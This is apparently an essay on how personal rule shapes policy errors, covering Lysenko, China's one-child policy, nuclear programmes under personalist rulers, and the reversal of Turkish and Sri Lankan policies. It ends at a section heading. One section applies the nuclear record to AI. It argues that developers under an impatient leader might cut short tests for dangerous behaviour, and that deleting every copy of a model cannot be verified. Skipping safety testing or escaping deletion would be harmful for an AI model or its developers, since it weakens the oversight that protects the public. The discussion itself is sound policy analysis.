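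Medvedev (2003) recounts in *Stalin och Lysenko* that on the evening of 27 July 1948, Stalin returned to the Kremlin after ten days of illness and received Lysenko, who had come for approval of a draft speech. Stalin edited the speech himself. By Kojevnikov's account, he corrected its politics. Lysenko had relied heavily on class rhetoric, which the party had largely dropped by then.

Lysenko gave the speech at a session of the agricultural academy that began four days later, before about 700 people. He had kept the preparations secret, and most of his critics were absent. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics, some of whom still thought the party would not rule on a scientific question. At the end, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined his report and approved it. Three of the eight recanted at once. Of the others, only the geneticist Joseph Rapoport never recanted,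 and the party expelled him.

### The damage and the legend

On 23 August 1948 the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. The best figures come from Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy of Sciences commission on the history of Soviet genetics. He counted 127 teachers dismissed that autumn alone, 66 of them professors, and estimated that several thousand people in all lost their jobs, rank or leadership posts.

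Most of the executions happened ten years before these dismissals, when the police were killing people of every profession, though popular accounts sometimes confuse the two. There is no reliable count of those who died for opposing Lysenko. At least three biologists killed themselves after the 1948 session.

The session badly damaged teaching and research. Officials destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists had bred for their experiments. Leningrad University resumed lectures on genetics only in 1955, and the first new Soviet textbook on the subject appeared in 1963. In the fifteen years between the session and that textbook, biologists elsewhere discovered the structure of DNA. The institutes of the Academy of Sciences lost fewer people because its president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, publicly endorsed Lysenko and in exchange was allowed to carry out the purge himself.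 Vavilov, who was Nikolai Vavilov's brother, wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful".

The damage to harvests is much harder to estimate. The famine of 1932–33 followed collectivisation and the seizure of grain. Lysenko did not cause it, as vernalization had only just begun. Some breeders also kept their existing methods and gave them a new name. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, told the 1948 session that his work rested on Michurin's ideas. The new label presumably did not affect the quality of his wheat. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much grain the country lost through Lysenko's methods, so claims that he starved millions of Soviet citizens go beyond the evidence.

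### From Stalin to Khrushchev

Lysenko's position was weaker in Stalin's last years than his victory suggests. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock, 2009) describes harsh criticism of him inside the Central Committee. Prezent lost all his posts in 1951, and in 1952 a botanical journal attacked Lysenko's views on species with Stalin's permission. Had Stalin lived longer, he might well have dropped Lysenko.

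After Stalin died in March 1953, Lysenko won over Khrushchev with new promises of higher yields. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter asking the party to end his control of biology. Lysenko gave up the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956, and physics institutes began to shelter genetics laboratories. But he stayed on as Khrushchev's personal adviser on agriculture, and in 1961 he became president again for a year.

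*Dialogues about knowledge and power in totalitarian political culture* (Kojevnikov, 1999) describes how the Academy of Sciences finally defied Khrushchev in June 1964. Its biologists had chosen Nikolai Nuzhdin, an ally of Lysenko, as a new member. A group of physicists and mathematicians organised votes against Nuzhdin's election, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov told the meeting that Lysenko's circle shared responsibility for a shameful period in Soviet science. The members rejected Nuzhdin. Khrushchev threatened to dissolve the Academy, though Kojevnikov takes the threat as an outburst of temper.

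When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, his support for Lysenko was some way down their list of his mistakes. Lysenko lost his protection and, in 1965, the directorship of the Institute of Genetics. His followers kept their positions longer. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the agricultural academy's 1948 session, ran the academy until 1978, and an unspoken ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

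### Why physics escaped

Lysenko's victory was not the usual result when Soviet politicians entered a scientific dispute. Kojevnikov (1998) points out that critics of the Stalinist system made Lysenko the leading example of ideology applied to science. In 1950 Stalin took the opposite side in linguistics, rejecting Nikolai Marr's home-grown "new doctrine" in favour of the comparative methods that linguists used everywhere else. A ruler can therefore back the better theory, but Holloway asks how Stalin, having claimed authority over science, could know that he was right, and neither biology nor linguistics offered an answer.

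Soviet physics also came close to a purge. In November 1948 Kaftanov and Sergei Vavilov drafted a request for a national conference against "idealism" in physics. The charge was that relativity and quantum mechanics conflicted with Marxist materialism. Much of the push came from physicists at Moscow University, who were feuding with the Academy over its control of journals and money. An organising committee held forty-one sessions, approved nearly all the speeches and expected 600 delegates on 21 March 1949, but the conference never met.

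According to the usual story, the bomb project saved physics because Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, warned Lavrenty Beria, the Politburo member in charge of it, that the conference would disrupt the work. Borinskaya and colleagues state as fact that only nuclear research prevented the conference. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists deliberately used the weapons project as a shield through the 1940s and 1950s. Holloway finds the Kurchatov story plausible but knows of no document that supports it.

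Kojevnikov does not believe that Kurchatov persuaded Beria or Stalin to cancel the conference. He argues that nobody could safely tell a Soviet leader that true philosophy might harm true physics, and that Kurchatov, who had yet to produce a bomb, lacked the influence to try. He finds no sign that Beria or Stalin took part. The records instead show a postponement with no new date. On 2 April Kaftanov proposed moving the conference to May. Dmitry Shepilov, the party's propaganda chief, agreed to the postponement but left out the date, and on 9 April the party's Secretariat approved his wording, apparently without much discussion. By October an official was describing the conference as cancelled.

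The first of these arguments looks weak. Holloway reports that in 1952 leading nuclear scientists did write to Beria that an article attacking quantum mechanics would harm the teaching of physics and so the atomic project. They had already carried out a successful test by then, so the letter is better evidence for Vizgin's shield in the 1950s than for March 1949. Kojevnikov's documents also date from after the conference had failed to open, so they don't explain the original delay. The story about Kurchatov is therefore unproven, but nobody has disproved it.

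The danger to physics may also have been smaller than the legend implies. The draft resolution condemned individual physicists, several of them Jewish, and would have shifted posts and funds towards the universities, but it did not ban any theory. Most importantly, Stalin never gave a verdict on physics, so a missing date in an official's note was enough to stop a conference that had taken months to prepare. No official could have stopped the purge of biology that way after Stalin had approved Lysenko's report.

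### How a theory loses its testers

Soviet officials gave Lysenko posts and farmland before his method had passed a proper trial. Supporting him then became a way to advance a career. Iohann Eichfeld, a former student of Vavilov who understood what genetics did for plant breeding, sided with Lysenko and, after Vavilov's arrest, took over his teacher's institute. Scientists who refused to support Lysenko lost their jobs, and some lost their lives. Eventually almost nobody trained to test the theory was in a position to report that it had failed.

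Stalin held that practice was the true test of theory, which sounds like a safeguard. But it works only if farms report honestly. Suppose an honest farm reports success with probability 0.8 if a method works and 0.2 if it doesn't. One such report multiplies the odds that the method works by four. Now suppose that nine farms in ten report success whatever happens. The chance of a favourable report is then

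0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if the method works, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 if it does not

so each favourable report multiplies the odds by only 0.98/0.92, or about 1.065. It takes twenty-two of them to equal one honest success. A report of failure is still as informative as ever, since only honest farms send one, and it divides the odds by four. By treating failures as the work of enemies, Lysenko and Stalin discarded the only reports worth much. An atomic bomb gave physicists a test that no frightened official could fake.

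### Song Jian and the one-child policy

A leadership can also go wrong by listening to a real scientist. After Mao's death, China's leaders wanted to base policy on science, and one of the scientists they listened to was Song Jian, a Soviet-trained missile specialist and an expert in cybernetics, the theory of controlling systems through feedback. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) quotes an account in the journal *Science* that calls him a protégé of Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist whose article had lent support to the impossible harvest claims of 1958. Qian's backing helped Song get an influential post.

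Song based his work on that of the Club of Rome, an international group known for computer models in which growth outruns the world's resources. According to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), he altered the group's work boldly and arbitrarily between 1978 and 1980, and persuaded the leadership that the scientific solution was one child for virtually every couple. Greenhalgh told Marketplace in 2010 that Song used the same formulas for population as for missiles, with different inputs.

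The formulas' projections could be no more accurate than those inputs, and China had no reliable population data at the time. A rough calculation shows how much the assumed birth rate matters. If women have f children each on average, and 2.1 would keep numbers steady, each generation is about f/2.1 times as large as the one before. Over four generations, roughly a century, an average of 3 children makes the newest generation about 4.2 times the size of the first, while an average of 2.3 makes it only 1.4 times as large. The projection is also a poor guide if families change their behaviour, as Chinese families already had. The average fell from nearly six children in 1970 to under three by 1979, before the one-child policy began.

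Liang Zhongtang, a Chinese critic of the one-child plan, objected in key meetings that many rural families found it unthinkable to have just one child. Song's model did not account for this, but Song's side won. The state then had to force the policy on the countryside with fines and, in many places, compulsory abortions and sterilisations.

Very little of this resembles Lysenko's career. Song's mathematics was sound, and Greenhalgh argues in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003) that the policy's core ideas came from Western science. Liang also did not have to disappear for Song to win. But the leaders could not check the equations themselves, and they treated the prestige of missile science as evidence about families. In effect, they relied on a single judge, whose errors passed straight into policy, much as a ruler's own would have.

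It is uncertain how much Song changed the leaders' minds. The party had pressed couples to have fewer children throughout the 1970s, so his projections may partly have justified what the leaders already wanted. Greenhalgh gives him a larger role in *Just One Child*, where she describes a handful of aerospace engineers taking over population policymaking. On either view, his forecast could only be tested over decades. The government kept the one-child rule, with exceptions, until the end of 2015.

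## How personal rule starts, runs and stops nuclear weapons programmes

Personal rule can affect whether a country starts a nuclear weapons programme, how well the work goes, and whether anyone stops it. There is fairly good evidence that it makes starting more likely, but only a handful of cases show how it affects stopping. Researchers disagree about how much it harms the work. Stalin and Gaddafi both ruled with hardly any constraint. Stalin never issued a verdict on physics as he had on biology, and his scientists tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Gaddafi wanted one for more than thirty years, but his scientists never came close to building it.

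### Which governments start a programme

Until about 2012, most studies found that a country's type of government had little bearing on whether it sought nuclear weapons. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) argue that those studies missed the effect because they treated all dictatorships as one group when comparing them with democracies. In their data, dictatorships that constrain the leader are about as likely as democracies to seek nuclear weapons, while personalist ones are much more likely than either.

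For nearly every country, Way and Weeks recorded whether it was pursuing nuclear weapons in each year from 1946 to 2009, dropping it from the data once it had them. They identified personalist regimes mainly with eight yes-or-no questions, similar to those in Geddes, Wright and Frantz's index. Their measure counts Mao and Stalin as personalist rulers but not Khrushchev. Historians disagree about when secret programmes began, so Way and Weeks ran the analysis with two published lists of dates, Singh and Way's, which includes Egypt and Libya, and Jo and Gartzke's, which does not.

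A simple comparison of personalist and other regimes could mislead, because a dangerous neighbourhood might both bring strongmen to power and make a country want nuclear weapons. But controlling for past conflicts would remove part of the effect being studied, because personalist rulers get into more conflicts. Way and Weeks therefore measured danger by the number of neighbouring states, which a ruler can hardly change.

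| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years spent pursuing the bomb, personalist regimes | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of years spent pursuing the bomb, all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuing it, relative to other regimes, fullest sample | 11 times | 25 times |
| Odds of pursuing it, relative to other regimes, smallest sample | 5 times | 6 times |
| Chance of starting in a given year, relative to other regimes | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |

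The odds come from a logistic regression, in which a coefficient b multiplies the odds by e^b. In the smallest sample, with Singh and Way's dates, b is 1.60, which multiplies the odds by 4.95. That sample leaves out very small economies and every year without economic data, including the years after 2000, when Libya and North Korea were still working on the bomb. Way and Weeks attribute most of the fall in the estimate to these missing observations. The effect halves without that decade, so it depends heavily on a few countries, although it remained significant when Way and Weeks removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

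For the question of starting, the bottom row is the best guide. The others count years of pursuit, so a programme that drags on counts many times over. By Singh and Way's dates, Libya contributes 34 years and France only six. The bottom row comes from a Cox model, which estimates the chance that a country that has not yet started will start this year:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the underlying chance at time t, x is 1 for a personalist regime and 0 for any other, and exp(β) is the ratio in the table. The two lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent range is about 0.9, which would mean no effect, to 6.7 for the estimate of 2.5, and 1.2 to 7.8 for the estimate of 3.0. Personal rule probably makes a start two or three times more likely, but the effect could be much smaller or larger. Still, most personalist rulers never try to build nuclear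 weapons, and the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India were all democracies when they built theirs.

The political scientist Mark Bell tested the variables used in statistical studies of proliferation and found that none consistently explained which countries sought the bomb or predicted cases outside the sample (discussed in Solingen and Malnight 2023, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*). He noted that this does not prove the variables have no effect, because there are more explanations than cases and many of the measures are poor.

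### Why a personal ruler might want the bomb

Way and Weeks explain why personalist dictators pursue nuclear weapons by looking at what these rulers want and what can stop them. A personalist dictator fears foreign intervention, but an army competent enough to resist it might also overthrow him. Nuclear weapons can deter intervention, and they depend on scientists, who are much less able than officers to stage a coup. They therefore appear to spare him the familiar choice between loyal subordinates and able ones. Some of these rulers also see great projects as proof of their own greatness. In *Making It Personal* (2014), the published version of the study, Way and Weeks stress the fear for the regime.

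Few people can refuse a personalist ruler money for a nuclear programme. Kim Jong Il's government spent large sums on its programme while much of North Korea went hungry in the 1990s. One estimate that Way and Weeks cite puts later spending at $700 million a year, nearly 2 percent of the country's income, which is about the share that the average country spends on its entire armed forces. Sanctions hurt such a ruler less than they hurt his subjects, and he can blame his problems on the foreigners who impose them.

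These arguments do not separate the effect of the leader's personality from the effect of the institutions. Way and Weeks note that people with extreme, even tyrannical, personalities often build personalist regimes for themselves. If so, some of the effect attributed to institutions comes from the kind of person who becomes ruler, and a more modest ruler with the same freedom might not want the bomb. Seeking the bomb is also not always a top-down error. Kim Jong Il could reasonably conclude from Saddam's fall that a bomb would keep him in power, though seeking one did his people far more harm than good. The statistics show that unconstrained leaders seek the bomb more often, but they do not show whether those leaders misjudge the decision more often.

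### Two explanations for failure

All seven states that set out to build nuclear weapons between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten that tried from 1970 onwards, three had succeeded by 2012, taking seventeen years on average. If the ten successes had been spread at random among the seventeen projects, the chance of all seven early projects succeeding would have been about 0.6 percent, so the drop in the success rate is very unlikely to be due to chance.

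In *A theory of nuclear weapons project efficiency and inefficiency*, a chapter of *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans (2012) attributes much of the slowdown in nuclear weapons projects to bad management. A weapons project depends on the daily work of thousands of scientists and technicians, who do it well if they have enough resources, control their own methods and feel proud of serving the country. A leader can help with what Hymans calls "inspiration and facilitation", but "intrusive command and control" wrecks the project. Hymans expects more meddling in neo-patrimonial states, where officials serve the ruler personally, than in states where law and routine constrain the ruler.

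Hymans argues that rulers interfere too much, but Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, draws on archives and fieldwork about Iraq and Libya to conclude that scientists mostly ran these programmes without interference from the ruler. Both men had weakened the state to protect themselves, which left it unable to plan or carry out a complicated project and left them unable to find out how the work was going. Neither ruler knew any nuclear science, and their scientists told them only part of the truth.

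In Libya the evidence favours Braut-Hegghammer, because the programme had enough problems to fail without anyone meddling in it. Gaddafi dismantled most state institutions in his Cultural Revolution of the 1970s. Scientists often failed to turn up for work, and the government could hardly dismiss them because it had so few. It hired Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during a conflict between the two countries in 1977 and apparently got better conditions. Staff left expensive equipment in its boxes because they feared the erratic electricity supply would break it. Sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet research reactor. Libyans worked throughout the 1980s on centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb, and produced nothing.

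### What went wrong in Iraq

Iraq is a less clear case. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor complex in June 1981, Saddam became more determined to have the bomb. In 1985 his leading scientists promised him a breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date. According to Braut-Hegghammer, nobody would tell him, and when they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency. Saddam then put that agency's head, his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, in charge of the programme.

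Hibbs (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of Hymans's book, summarises the case against Kamel. The project was making slow headway with electromagnets, which separate out the lighter uranium needed for a bomb. Kamel switched the effort to centrifuges, frightened the scientists with unrealistic deadlines and bought equipment on the black market, which exposed the programme to foreign scrutiny. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he launched a crash programme. By the end of the war in 1991, Iraq had spent a billion dollars and accumulated no enriched uranium from its centrifuges.

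Braut-Hegghammer thinks that the programme had begun to make progress after the reorganisation, partly because Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad. On this account, Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. This judgement is counterfactual, but if it is right, Kamel's intrusion may have helped the programme, which is awkward for Hymans's argument. The invasion, a decision that had little to do with physics, would also be Saddam's most damaging error for the programme. Kamel falsely told Saddam that autumn that Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb.

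McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, debated Hymans's book with him, and Iraq was one of the main points of dispute. Gaurav Kampani argued that Saddam did not interfere with the scientists from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. He blamed Jafar Dhia Jafar, the scientist in charge, who insisted on his own approach over the proven American method and kept his teams from talking to one another. Iraq also lacked skilled workers and industry. Kampani asked why Saddam's chemical weapons and ballistic missile programmes succeeded if personal rule ruined the nuclear one.

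One possible answer is that those projects were easier to check. A ruler needs no technical training to see whether a missile flies. A uranium project can go on for years before it has anything to show, and until then he depends on what the scientists tell him. Kampani similarly argues that the leader's main difficulty is judging experts, and that secrecy makes this worse by removing the outsiders who would normally review the work.

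Juan Perón, the president of Argentina, had fallen out with the country's scientists and, on his own judgement, trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian who said he knew nuclear secrets. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. The next year he let a committee of Argentine scientists inspect the laboratory. They found that Richter had not achieved fusion, and Perón closed the laboratory.

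### China's bomb and North Korea's

Mao's China should have failed to build a bomb under either theory. Mao had far more influence over daily life than Saddam, and he wanted the bomb badly. China began pursuing the bomb in 1955, by Singh and Way's dates, and tested its first device on 16 October 1964, after nine years that included the famine.

Hymans gives much of the credit for China's nuclear weapons programme to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran it and protected its scientists from political campaigns. Mao gave the programme priority and money, and Nie decided how to use them. In his reply to the roundtable, Hymans says the party also contained two camps, one around Mao and another around Liu Shaoqi that wanted regular procedures. The programme did well when Liu's camp was stronger and suffered when Mao's was. Hymans says that institutions are "not destiny" and that an exceptional manager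 can overcome them.

This is plausible history, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. If a personal ruler's project fails, the failure can be put down to his meddling, and if it succeeds, the success can be put down to somebody shielding the scientists. Matthew Fuhrmann raised a related objection in the roundtable. He classed Stalin's Soviet Union as neo-patrimonial, yet its bomb project was the second most efficient ever. Fuhrmann noted that Hymans attributes this in his book to Soviet leaders' respect for the scientists' autonomy, which supports Hymans's account of management but not his account of institutions. Way and Weeks avoid this problem by calling Stalin's state personalist but not neo-patrimonial, because it had a working bureaucracy.

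China also had Soviet aid, which, according to Shen's *Between Aid and Restriction*, built up a comprehensive nuclear industry before the last advisers left in August 1960, too late for their departure to stop the bomb. In his July 1960 *Report by Nie Rongzhen to Mao Zedong Regarding Science and Technology*, Nie complained that the Soviets were withholding key technical data. The historian Zuoyue Wang gives weight to nationalism in explaining why physicists joined the weapons programme after enduring harsh political purges. Soviet aid and the physicists' nationalism would have helped China whether or not Nie was a brilliant manager.

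In 1961, with China still starving, officials argued over whether to go on with the nuclear weapons programme. The Nuclear Museum, an American history site, records that Mao decided to continue. The encyclopedia article *Two Bombs, One Satellite* dates the disagreement to 1961 and 1962 and says that a committee under Zhou Enlai, Nie and others took over direction in November 1962. Mao could impose the programme's cost on a hungry country, as Kim Jong Il later did, but he left the work to able people with the authority to give orders.

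Nie's protection had limits. In 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, attackers beat the missile expert Yao Tongbin to death. The project to launch missiles from submarines was fully exposed to Mao's politics, though Kampani points out that it was still slow in the calmer years after his death. But China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, at the height of the disorder and less than three years after its first atomic test, which suggests that political turmoil does not always ruin such work. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, in March 1966, five months before the Cultural Revolution began, a meeting under Zhou approved the nuclear missile test that Red Guards are wrongly said to have carried out without permission.

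North Korea fits the prediction that personalist regimes will be slow to build nuclear weapons. By Singh and Way's dates, it took 26 years, from 1980 to its first test in 2006. In the 2013 roundtable, Kampani still called it hugely unsuccessful at building warheads that explode reliably and long-range missiles that reach their targets. In 2017 it tested a device many times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and flew missiles with the range to reach the United States. The essay collection *Navigating the New Nuclear Map* reports that Kim Jong Un has since revised the country's nuclear doctrine to guard against attempts to kill the leadership. A badly run programme can still succeed if the ruler never has to give it up. Hymans's theory explains why other countries had so much time to stop North Korea, but they failed to do so.

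### How South Africa and Libya gave up

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished bombs and part of a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. Soon afterwards he told a small group of ministers and officials that he meant to end the programme, and on 26 February 1990 he ordered them to dismantle the weapons. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, in July 1991. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993.

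F. W. de Klerk and very few others quickly decided to end South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, but he was not a personalist ruler. He answered to a cabinet and a party that had just pushed out his predecessor, P. W. Botha, and either could in principle have turned against him. The armed forces and the state arms company also had reason to object. Most of the people who might have resisted did not know about the programme because it had always been secret, and that secrecy had also kept them from objecting when it started.

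Circumstances made the choice to stop easier. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and South Africa's white government wanted an end to sanctions and expected to share power with the African National Congress. Critics suspect that it also did not want a black government to inherit the bomb. A larger group might well have made the same choice in the same circumstances.

Libya better illustrates one man's authority. In March 2003 Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, approached Britain about ending the weapons programmes. In October Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up the programmes entirely, and American aircraft began removing equipment and documents the next month. No army council or legislature had to agree to the decision, and although some of Gaddafi's old comrades probably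 disliked it, they could not block it.

Gaddafi had less to give up than de Klerk, because his programme had produced very little. Fear played some part in his decision, since the United States was preparing to invade Iraq when the talks began. But the American diplomat Martin Indyk later said that Libyan envoys had offered to discuss their weapons in 1999, when sanctions were the main pressure. Solingen and Malnight argue that since the 1970s countries have mostly abandoned the bomb when their leaders decided to open up to the world economy. Libya and South Africa both fit this argument, which does not depend on how many people make the decision.

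Choosing these two cases makes the idea that concentrated power is good at stopping nuclear weapons programmes look better supported than it is. The table lists all nine countries that pursued the bomb and then gave up the attempt or the weapons, according to Way and Weeks's updated version of Singh and Way's dates.

| Country | Years of pursuit or possession | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1967–1977 | American pressure |
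| South Korea | 1970–1978 | American pressure |
| Australia | 1961–1973 | A new elected government ratified the treaty |
| Egypt | 1965–1974 | Shortage of money and a turn towards the United States |
| Argentina and Brazil | 1978–1990 | Two elected presidents renounced the bomb together |
| Iraq | 1982–1995 | Defeat in war and United Nations inspectors |
| South Africa | 1974–1991 | De Klerk's decision |
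| Libya | 1970–2003 | Gaddafi's decision |

Counting the first and last years, Libya's programme lasted 34 years, while the other seven that ended without a bomb lasted about 12 on average. Gaddafi's authority let him end the programme quickly, and he could have done so in any of those years, but it also meant that nobody else could. Elected governments in Australia, Argentina and Brazil ended theirs sooner, and Saddam's programme ended only after other countries had defeated him.

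When one man makes the decision, he can also suddenly go back on it. Leaked American diplomatic cables describe how, in November 2009, Libya suddenly refused to let a last shipment of highly enriched uranium leave for Russia, apparently because Gaddafi felt he had not received the rewards he expected. The shipment left a month later. In 2011 NATO bombed his forces, and rebels killed him. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* notes that two dictators who ended their programmes later lost both power and their lives, which gives other dictators a personal reason to refuse to end theirs. De Klerk could leave office and live quietly, so giving up the bomb did not endanger him in the same way.

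### How far the nuclear record applies to AI

The argument about motives probably also applies to advanced AI. A ruler who fears foreign powers and distrusts his own generals has reason to want AI, since it could provide military strength and surveillance while requiring him to trust fewer people. He would also find it hard to judge what his experts tell him. Saddam's scientists promised a breakthrough without saying what it would be, and an official asked when his country will have AGI could easily do the same.

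The findings about running a project apply less well to AI. Governments ran nearly every weapons programme discussed here, while private companies build most of the leading AI systems. A ruler who has weakened his own ministries may still have capable firms in his country, with staff who have their own reasons to do good work. AI also advances faster. Even the successful early bomb projects took seven years on average, which left time for diplomats to act, while AI companies release markedly stronger models several times a year. Other countries have sometimes been able to rely on a dictator's incompetence to delay his bomb, but they should not expect it to delay his country's AI projects.

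An even larger difference is that bad management could make AI more dangerous, whereas it helped keep Saddam and Gaddafi from getting a bomb, which made the rest of the world safer. An AI project has to produce a capable system and also keep it under control, and a leader's impatience can weaken that control without making the system less capable. Users soon notice if a model is weak, but they may not notice that its developer cut short the tests for dangerous behaviour. Staff who know may be as reluctant to speak up as Saddam's scientists were in 1987.

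Stopping advanced AI would also differ from stopping South Africa's bomb programme. De Klerk's order went to a few organisations that already answered to the state, and most of the people who might have objected did not know about the bombs. An order to halt advanced AI would go to companies with investors and millions of customers, who would hear of it at once and could lobby or sue where courts and legislatures allow it. A personal ruler could override them more easily than an elected president could. South Africa's engineers could melt down the uranium from six bombs, and an auditor could check the quantities, but a ruler who ordered companies to delete a model would have no comparable way to confirm that every copy was gone.

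## How a leader's errors end

A ruler's mistaken policy can end in four ways. He can change his mind, as Gaddafi did about Libya's nuclear programme, his colleagues can overrule him or remove him, or he can die. The table gives dated cases of each, with the time from clear evidence of failure to reversal.

| Policy | How it ended | Clear evidence of failure | Reversal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
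| Sri Lanka's ban on chemical fertiliser | The president changed course | July 2021 | November 2021 | 4 months |
| China's zero-COVID policy | Xi's leadership changed course | April 2022 | December 2022 | 8 months |
| Turkey's low interest rates | The president changed course | December 2021 | June 2023 | 18 months |
| China's investment rush of 1956 | Colleagues overruled Mao | Spring 1956 | June 1956 | A few months |
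| Khrushchev's party and farm schemes | Colleagues removed him | Autumn 1963 | November 1964 | About 13 months |
| China's ban on household farming | Mao died | 1961 | 1980 | About 19 years |

The starting dates are judgements about when the leader could first have known that the policy was failing. If Turkey's delay were counted from 2018, when investors first reacted badly to the president's theory, it would be five years. Six hand-picked cases also can't show how long such delays usually last.

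### Leaders who changed course

In May 2018 Erdoğan told investors in London that he would fight inflation by lowering interest rates. Economists normally recommend raising them, and Al-Monitor's *Turkey* (2018) describes the investors' "shock and disbelief". If people expect prices to rise by 20 percent a year and the interest rate on loans is 15 percent, the real interest rate (the stated rate minus expected inflation) is −5 percent. People then borrow and spend more because borrowers gain, while savers swap their lira for dollars to avoid losses. The lira falls, imports cost more, and inflation rises further.

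Erdoğan's theory has a distant relative in academic economics. Rearranging the definition of the real rate gives

i = r + π

where i is the stated interest rate, r the real rate and π expected inflation. If productivity and similar forces fix r in the long run, a country with a permanently lower i must also have lower inflation. Some economists, called neo-Fisherians after Irving Fisher, conclude that a central bank could bring inflation down by committing itself to a low rate. This could work only if people expected inflation to fall. A bank that cuts its rate on political orders while prices are accelerating gives them reason to expect the opposite.

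In 2018 Erdoğan gave way within weeks, and the central bank raised interest rates on 23 May and 7 June to support the lira. Constitutional changes that took full effect that July let him appoint and dismiss the bank's governors by decree. *Turkey* (2024), a report by the risk-analysis firm RANE, counts six governors since 2019, several of them dismissed for not keeping rates low. Erdoğan dismissed Naci Ağbal in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the rate. His successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, began cutting it that September, when inflation was already close to 20 percent.

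By the summer of 2023 the lira had fallen from 8.5 to the dollar to 26, according to a commentary on the Jordanian site Ammon News. Inflation had peaked at 85.5 percent, the central bank's net foreign reserves had turned negative, and officials had issued more than 250 rules to prop up the policy. *Unorthodox Monetary Policy Leads to Rising Inflation and a Depreciating Currency*, published in Economic Policy, reports that after the first rate cuts, rates on consumer loans and government bonds rose instead of falling, because a central bank under political pressure loses its influence over expectations.

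Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023 and appointed a new finance minister and a new governor the next month. He said at the time that his own view of interest rates had not changed but that he had agreed to let his minister act. On 22 June the bank raised its rate from 8.5 to 15 percent, according to the BBC's *Turkey hikes interest rates as Erdogan stages economic U-turn*. The rate reached 50 percent in March 2024, when inflation was still close to 70 percent, according to The Conversation's *Turkey's economy is paying the price for years of policy mistakes*. Erdoğan could still dismiss the bank's governor.

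Erdoğan held the same belief in both episodes. In 2018, before he controlled the central bank, he retreated in about three weeks. In the second episode, when he did control it, he took about 18 months. Other things had changed too. Many foreign investors had already left, and deposits from friendly governments helped pay for the defence of the lira. The prospect of an election did not shorten the delay. The opposition promised a return to normal interest rates and lost with 48 percent of the vote, and Erdoğan reversed the policy only after the election.

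Sri Lanka's president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, backed down much sooner. In his 2019 election campaign, he had promised to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In April 2021 he banned imports of chemical fertiliser and pesticides with immediate effect, partly to save foreign currency. In July, as farmers' stocks ran down, a Colombo research firm surveyed them. Three-quarters relied heavily on chemical fertiliser, and 85 percent expected smaller harvests, according to *Sri Lanka’s Plunge Into Organic Farming Brings Disaster*. Verité Research's *Organic Fertiliser Transition in Sri Lanka* calls their answers an early warning of a food shortage. In October, according to the Indian magazine Swarajya, the government dismissed a leading agricultural scientist who had publicly predicted shortages. The government rolled back the ban in November.

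By then much of the damage was unavoidable. Farmers sow the main rice crop from September, world fertiliser prices were close to their peak, and the country had little foreign currency left to buy fertiliser. Jeevika Weerahewa, an agricultural economist, expected rice yields to fall by 30 percent even without the ban, according to The Western Producer's *Sri Lanka rolls back fertilizer ban, but yields may not rebound*. A later study, described in the Sri Lankan newspaper The Morning, found that the area under rice shrank by only 5 percent, so most of the loss came from poorer yields. Rice imports rose from 15,770 tonnes in 2020 to 147,091 in 2021, Global Press Journal reported, and more than nine-tenths of the 2021 imports arrived in the last two months of the year. Rajapaksa fled the country in July 2022, during protests over an economic collapse that the ban had contributed to.

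Sri Lanka held competitive elections, but parliament had widened the president's powers in October 2020, and no minister or expert body stopped the fertiliser ban before it took effect. Democracy probably helped more in reversing the ban than in preventing it, since farmers could protest and researchers could publish their doubts. The evidence also came quickly, because a crop without fertiliser can fail within one season.

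### How China left zero-COVID

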